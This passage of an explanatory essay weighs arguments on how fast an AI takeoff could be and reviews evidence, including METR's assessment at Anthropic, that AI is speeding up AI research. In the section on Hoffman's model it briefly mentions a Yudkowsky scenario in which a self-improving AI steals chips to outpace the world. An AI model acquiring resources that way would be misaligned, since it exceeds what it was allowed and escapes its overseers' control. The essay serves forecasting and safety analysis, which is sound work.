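Even threefold growth would be far faster than anything human research has achieved. Forethought's estimate also assumes that companies use every improvement to run more copies, but they could instead run fewer, more capable ones. These replies make a large acceleration plausible once AI can replace researchers, but they don't show that takeoff would happen within a year, and Forethought's headline figure is a decade.

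3. *Spare hardware may be waiting for better algorithms.*

A hardware overhang makes a late discovery more abrupt than an early one. Suppose researchers could have found a better learning method in 2026 but find it only in 2031. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, they can run almost 100 times as many copies on the first day as they could have in 2026.

But few of the world's AI chips are idle. Companies rent them out or use them for their own models, and as those models become more useful, a newcomer will have to pay more to outbid the existing users. This objection fails if the new method gets far more from each chip, because its owners could then afford to outbid everyone else. The data centres that companies are building for language models would become the overhang. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects something like this. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses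 that AI as capable and fast as a person could run on one gaming graphics chip, and that there will be enough chips for hundreds of millions of such AIs almost as soon as anyone can build the first.

4. *A new learning method may arrive late and need little further development.*

Byrnes does not think language models will ever become superintelligent. He believes that people have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he takes the human brain as proof that one exists. Its design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and without modification it has produced farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

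Byrnes expects that once a method of this kind does anything impressive, researchers will need between zero and 30 person-years, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. He compares the new method to AlphaZero. Getting a program that learns through self-play to the level of a skilled person is hard, but getting it far beyond that takes little extra work. In his view, the takeoff would be fast even if no AI helped to improve another.

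A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that a weaker, less efficient version would come first. In the commenter's view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a huge cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would smooth the transition. The commenter adds that AlphaZero's progress was less abrupt than it sounds, estimating that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

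Byrnes had anticipated this kind of objection. He argues that anyone who expects slow progress must name an obstacle that would still let the new method do impressive things but would keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. The commenter suggests inefficiency, since early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain and closing that gap would take time.

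Neither of them can cite measurements of a method that doesn't exist yet, and Byrnes presents his figures as guesses. He concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, though he lists exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compared language models to ordinary research aids such as search engines. That comparison looks too dismissive now that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, but better language models don't show that a far more efficient method is impossible.

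### Premises for a gradual takeoff

1. *A slightly worse AI will come first and will already have transformed the world.*

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff is economic. If somebody can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train a weaker AI, which would still have transformed the world and brought in enormous earnings over those six months. Investors would therefore fund the weaker systems as soon as they became possible.

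Yudkowsky accepts that there will be forerunners but argues that they may have little effect, even if they contain nearly all of the technology. For example, he knows of no cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. Outside obstacles can also keep improvements from having a visible effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up its release if regulators take most of the time.

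Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor behaves very differently when each reaction causes an average of 1.001 further reactions than when it causes 0.999.

However, a reactor close to the threshold already multiplies neutrons from a steady outside source tenfold at 0.9, a hundredfold at 0.99 and a thousandfold at 0.999. A self-improvement loop with a strength of 0.9 would likewise make AI progress ten times as fast as outside growth alone, and people would notice. How much warning they got would depend on how quickly the loop strengthened. Yudkowsky suggested that mediocre self-improvement might last a month or even an hour. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that language models have spent more than a year in this middle range, which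 supports Christiano's view, at least for this kind of AI.

2. *Large discontinuities are rare in past technologies.*

The most systematic evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looks at 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

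| | More than 10 years | More than 100 years | More than 100 years and a clear break from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the 14 discontinuities in the last column to ten events. Such discontinuities are rarer than the table suggests, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked discontinuous. Even among these trends, the average was only about one clear break of this size per thousand years. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a rougher count that found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. On the paper's assumption that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, four would remain.

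Whether progress looks sudden depends on the measure and on the trend used for comparison. Nuclear weapons made roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but no clear progress in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made 11 jumps of more than ten years compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none compared with a trend that assumes accelerating growth. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one critic objects that people pick the measure and the time window to suit their story.

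There is some evidence that the measures people care about most improve more smoothly, as Christiano's argument implies. Of the 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as single features of a product, such as a ship's size, 11 had a jump equal to more than a century of progress. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product does its job had one. But six trends is a small sample, and the researchers did not choose it at random.

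The historical record is also better evidence about sudden jumps than about the speed of progress. In 1956 the British jet Fairey Delta 2 set an airspeed record that was only 19 years ahead of the trend. Afterwards, records rose by an average of 129 miles an hour each year, compared with 16 before. If AI progress made a similar turn, the jump would be modest, but progress in the following years would be eight times as fast as before.

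3. *Growth comes from whole economies, not single projects.*

Hanson estimates that human output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times as fast again. A third shift of similar size would cut the doubling time to roughly three weeks to three months.

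Hanson is nevertheless a gradualist in one sense, because he expects many firms and countries to share in even very rapid growth. He bases this on the two earlier changes, when no single tribe or workshop outgrew the rest of the world combined. Other people copied the new techniques, and the innovators needed materials, skills and customers from elsewhere.

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first eight took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. None took less than a third as long as the one before, so going directly from a 20-year doubling to a one-year doubling would be unprecedented in this record. The early figures are rough, though, and the acceleration has stopped. The ninth doubling took 20 years, and the current one is taking longer.

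Yudkowsky objects that none of this history includes a mind that can read its own source code, make copies of itself and experiment on them. If the speed of human thought has held growth back until now, past growth is a poor guide to growth without that limit. This objection weakens Hanson's dates more than his argument about sharing, because an AI that can rewrite itself still needs to get chips and electricity from others.

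4. *A lone self-improver has to outpace everyone else's research.*

Hoffman points out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that for one AI to leave the rest of the world behind, self-improvement must be the *fastest* way for it to become more capable, not just a rapid one. If it could improve faster by earning money and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on progress in the wider economy.

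In Hoffman's model an AI's capability depends on its software S and its hardware H through S^α × H^β. The AI can spend its effort on improving its own software or on earning money to buy hardware. The best share to spend on software is

α ÷ (α + β),

whatever hardware costs. If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half of its effort working for other people. If software has a weight of 0.9 and hardware 0.1, it should spend 90 per cent of its effort on itself. So Hoffman's argument has much less force if Byrnes is right that advanced AI will need very little hardware. It also assumes that the AI pays for its chips, while in one of Yudkowsky's scenarios the AI steals them.

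Hoffman expects no single winner if AI developers share their algorithms or license them for a fee, because anyone could then assemble a leading system. Suppose one project does a tenth of the world's AI research and keeps its results secret while everybody else publishes. It has all of the results and its rivals have nine tenths, a modest lead. The lead becomes large only if the project's own AI makes its research grow much faster than everybody else's, or if the others stop publishing too.

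Hoffman's argument, like Hanson's point about sharing, is about who pulls ahead. The AI industry as a whole could still take off within months without any single company controlling it.

### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the world goes from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling without such a period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today.

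AI Impacts searched history for similar breaks, in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. It points to the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, for which estimates of output are very uncertain. Christiano does not treat the lack of recent examples as decisive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

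A takeoff that is slow by this test can still be very quick. If output grew normally until 2030, doubled by 2034, and doubled again by 2035, the takeoff would count as slow, although only five years would separate an ordinary economy from one that doubles in a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes Christiano's version of continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view.

The reverse can also happen. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI might improve steadily for years but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output much until late. A reply to that post works through the case in which AI can do exactly the same work as people, so their outputs can simply be added. The table extends the calculation to faster growth, assuming human output stays constant.

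| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 100% of human output | 98% |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With threefold growth, a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the four-year doubling, so takeoff counts as slow. With tenfold growth it counts as fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate in every row, with no breakthrough or jump.

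### Explosions in software, chips and industry

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion according to what AI systems improve. In the first, a software explosion, they find better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. In the second, they also design better chips. In the third, AI and robots expand the whole industrial base, including chip factories, power stations and the mines that supply them.

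Software, chips and chip factories would improve at different speeds because each round of improvement takes a different amount of time. Developers can use a new algorithm within minutes if it only changes how a model runs, or within months if they have to train a new model. A new chip typically takes a year or more to design and several more months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes years to build. If one round takes three months for software, 18 months for chips and three years for factories, ten rounds take 2.5 years for software, 15 years for chips and 30 years for factories. Capable AI and robots would shorten all these times, but probably software's the most.

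A software explosion would start soonest, but it could also be the first to stall, because it would be limited by the computing power of existing chips. An industrial explosion would be slower at first but could continue until it ran short of energy, materials or space. A single company could carry out a software explosion inside its own data centres, whereas an industrial one would need factories and resources in many countries.

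Byrnes and Yudkowsky are talking mainly about software, while Christiano's test measures the output of the whole economy. An AI company could have a software explosion in six months, but industry might then need several years to put the results to use. World output might therefore double over four years before it first doubled in one, which would make takeoff slow by Christiano's test even though AI ability had grown quickly.

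### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Tom Davidson's forecasts show how much the definition of takeoff matters. His report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, defines it as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives his probabilities under this definition and under one that counts only AI research and development.

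| Length of takeoff | From 20% to 100% of all cognitive work | From 20% to 100% of AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Both columns describe the same forecast. Davidson thinks AI will automate its own research before it automates the rest of the economy. He expects AI research to be moving fast already by the time AI can do 20 per cent of all work, so the remaining time is shorter.

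The words "slow" and "fast" cause as much confusion as the starting point. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. By his standard, Christiano's "slow" takeoff could be moderate.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a slightly weaker AI would have a large effect on the world. Byrnes and his critics disagree about how much computing power and further work a new learning method would need. Hoffman's argument depends on whether companies keep their algorithms secret and how much hardware matters. These are factual questions, most of which nobody can answer yet.

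Christiano and Byrnes make different predictions, which will become easier to judge as AI develops. Christiano's argument implies that companies will make a great deal of money selling weaker versions of the same technology for years before AI far exceeds people. Byrnes expects the decisive technology to remain obscure and little used until two years or less before superintelligence. Language models have followed Christiano's pattern so far, but Byrnes would say they are the wrong technology to watch.

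## How much AI already speeds up AI research

People who discuss how much AI speeds up AI research may mean any of four quantities. A person's uplift is how many times more work that person gets done with AI than without it. An organisation's research speed is how fast it finds better algorithms and training methods. The growth rate of capabilities is how fast its models improve, which also depends on how quickly it adds computing power. The fourth quantity is how much of any rise in that growth rate is due to AI, rather than to a bigger budget or a discovery people made without AI.

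### From merged code to better models

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. The table shows how little this increase might improve the models, under simple assumptions about how much each input matters.

| Quantity | Assumption | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic's count | 8 times |
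| A person's research output | code has a weight of one third, other work two thirds | 8^(1/3) = 2 times |
| The organisation's research speed | labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight | √2 = 1.41 times |
| Growth rate of capabilities | half of growth comes from better algorithms, half from more training compute | (1.41 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.21 times |

If outsiders then saw capabilities growing 1.5 times as fast as before, AI would account for about two fifths of the acceleration (0.21 out of the extra 0.5).

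METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) analysed the eightfold figure in a note in July. Assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, he found that researchers' uplift from coding agents alone was above 2 in every model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the eightfold rise amounts to a fourfold one, and the value in the second row of the table falls from 2 to about 1.6.

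In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards to estimate how much uplift would double the growth rate of capabilities. If half of growth comes from algorithms and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. With equal weights for labour and experiments, that requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at four to nine times at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers will have used up the easier ideas faster.

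Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and colleagues instead assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Under that assumption, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes about 2.2 times as much labour, rather than nine times.

### Self-reports and trials

Anthropic's staff report an uplift close to Cotra's figure. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

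Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. If effective labour really had risen 12-fold, Chan and colleagues' assumption would also imply software progress about 30 times as fast as before, and nobody has measured anything like that. So either the staff overestimate their uplift, or extra labour helps much less than Chan and colleagues assume, or both.

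People have misjudged before how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first trial, published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust polls in which people estimate their own speedup.

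Such trials are now harder to run. METR began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour (METR 2026). The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. This method started to fail as AI tools spread, because developers may not submit tasks they would hate to do without AI. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five and not help with the rest, it would save her a quarter of her working time. But if she didn't submit those five tasks, the trial would show no saving.

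### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on a whole organisation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

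METR measured capabilities with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

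That range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval doesn't account for every way the estimate might be wrong. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

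The result also depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. It says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

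Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

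METR's judgement is more credible than a company's announcement because METR is independent. It accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its staff had initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because it would have to overcome diminishing returns and the fact that progress depends on computing power. Most of those who worked on the project now believe the acceleration is real, although they still disagree among themselves.

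### Why outsiders see a smaller change

Epoch AI's public index shows no such doubling, and Anthropic's published figures were lower than METR's. In its September system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in that card and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

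Unreleased models account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had not yet released, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. A constant delay between training and release doesn't slow public progress, but people outside the company see an acceleration several months late.

These recent models matter because a single jump can look like faster growth. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. If it jumps by 14 points once and then returns to its old pace, it gains 29 points in the year of the jump. It would also gain 29 points that year if its pace had permanently risen to 29 points a year, so only the scores after the jump can show which happened. The released models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in pace, as Zvi concedes,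 but the unreleased models are not.

A mixture of a one-time jump and faster growth is still possible. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart, on which the recent trend is about 29 points a year. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. Mythos was a larger kind of model than Anthropic had released until then, so some of the jump may be a gain from size that the company can't repeat every year. With so few models, the choice between this reading and a plain doubling is partly a matter of taste, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might settle it.

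Progress on benchmarks can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four public measures and found it in three, starting around the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found none in the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. These tasks give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the contrast suggests that part of the measured acceleration comes from training models on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

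### The part due to AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this figure very uncertain. If capabilities are growing 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made them grow about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its reasons for now attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted.

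One rival explanation is more computing power. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so it can't explain the change. But laboratories also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this use probably did grow faster. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them on. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

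labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically, and compute for 45 per cent. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent would give AI 44 per cent of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

Whether AI deserves credit for the gains from the extra chips depends on the question. It arguably does if the question is what would have happened without AI, since Anthropic would have had no use for those chips without AI to write the experiments. But it does not if the question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because then the extra chips would not be there. Tadepalli's argument also rests on what a company had reason to do, and the figures that would show what Anthropic did are not public.

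Another measure is Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to ratings made by the company's own models. The index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude can also speed up the other 74 per cent by helping people who remain in charge, and METR's interviewees said that most of the acceleration came from such help rather than from autonomous work.

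Zvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. Rapid growth from under 1 per cent is weak evidence for this, because the work Claude took over first was presumably the easiest to hand over, and the last few per cent may include choosing what to research.

### Thresholds and earlier forecasts

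Anthropic has committed to treating a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning sign. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the change is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power. In a document filed for its stock-market launch in November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

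Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. METR's central estimate is close enough to 2 to make her reading plausible, but the lower part of its range is too far below 2 to do so. Tadepalli's objection also applies directly to the second condition.

Anthropic's public statements seem to have lagged behind the actual acceleration of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the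 company's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully, which is roughly what METR later found.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework classifies a model as "High" in AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it makes a generation of model improvement take a fifth as long as in 2024, and sustains this for several months. OpenAI reportedly classified a version of its Astra model as High in November 2026. Even if that classification is right, it doesn't imply that OpenAI's models are improving faster than before, because the High threshold concerns how much a model helps individual researchers rather than the pace of model improvement.

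Few forecasters expected a change of this size so soon. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that growth in *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A 1.9-fold rise at one company is well short of a tripling, but it came three years before 2029, and the superforecasters would probably now raise their estimate.

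### Why a doubling is not yet self-sustaining

A self-improvement loop with a strength below the threshold of 1 can still double the speed of AI progress, because a loop of strength s eventually multiplies growth from outside inputs by 1 ÷ (1 − s). The table uses this formula to find the strength that would explain a given speed-up, assuming the loop was negligible before and outside inputs still grow at the same rate.

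| Growth compared with before, counting only AI's contribution | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 1.7 times | 0.41 |
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |

The value for a doubling is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from entirely different figures, and above the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's estimate. The agreement with the 0.56 figure may be partly luck, because both calculations are rough.

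The formula gives the speed-up after growth has settled at a steady rate, and nobody knows whether it has. A loop stronger than 1 would also pass through a doubling before reaching higher speeds. Growth that stays at twice the old rate would point to a loop weaker than 1. If the growth rate kept rising while staff and computing power stayed constant, the loop would be stronger than 1, but Anthropic's inputs did not stay constant. METR found that growth in training compute did not accelerate, which doesn't mean that it stopped.

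The same distinction limits what one can infer from the lack of visible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Also, a company that expects to keep adding chips may see no shortage ahead, even though one with a fixed number could quickly run short.

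Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main difficulty, which her own reasoning about uplift contains, is that ideas get harder to find, so researchers need ever more help from AI just to keep up the new pace. If the return to research is 1, and algorithmic efficiency now triples every six months instead of every year, research effort must also triple every six months. Staff at Anthropic say their uplift doubled within a few months. But if labour and experiments have equal weight, doubling labour raises research effort by only 41 per cent, and the rest of the increase would have to come from more chips.
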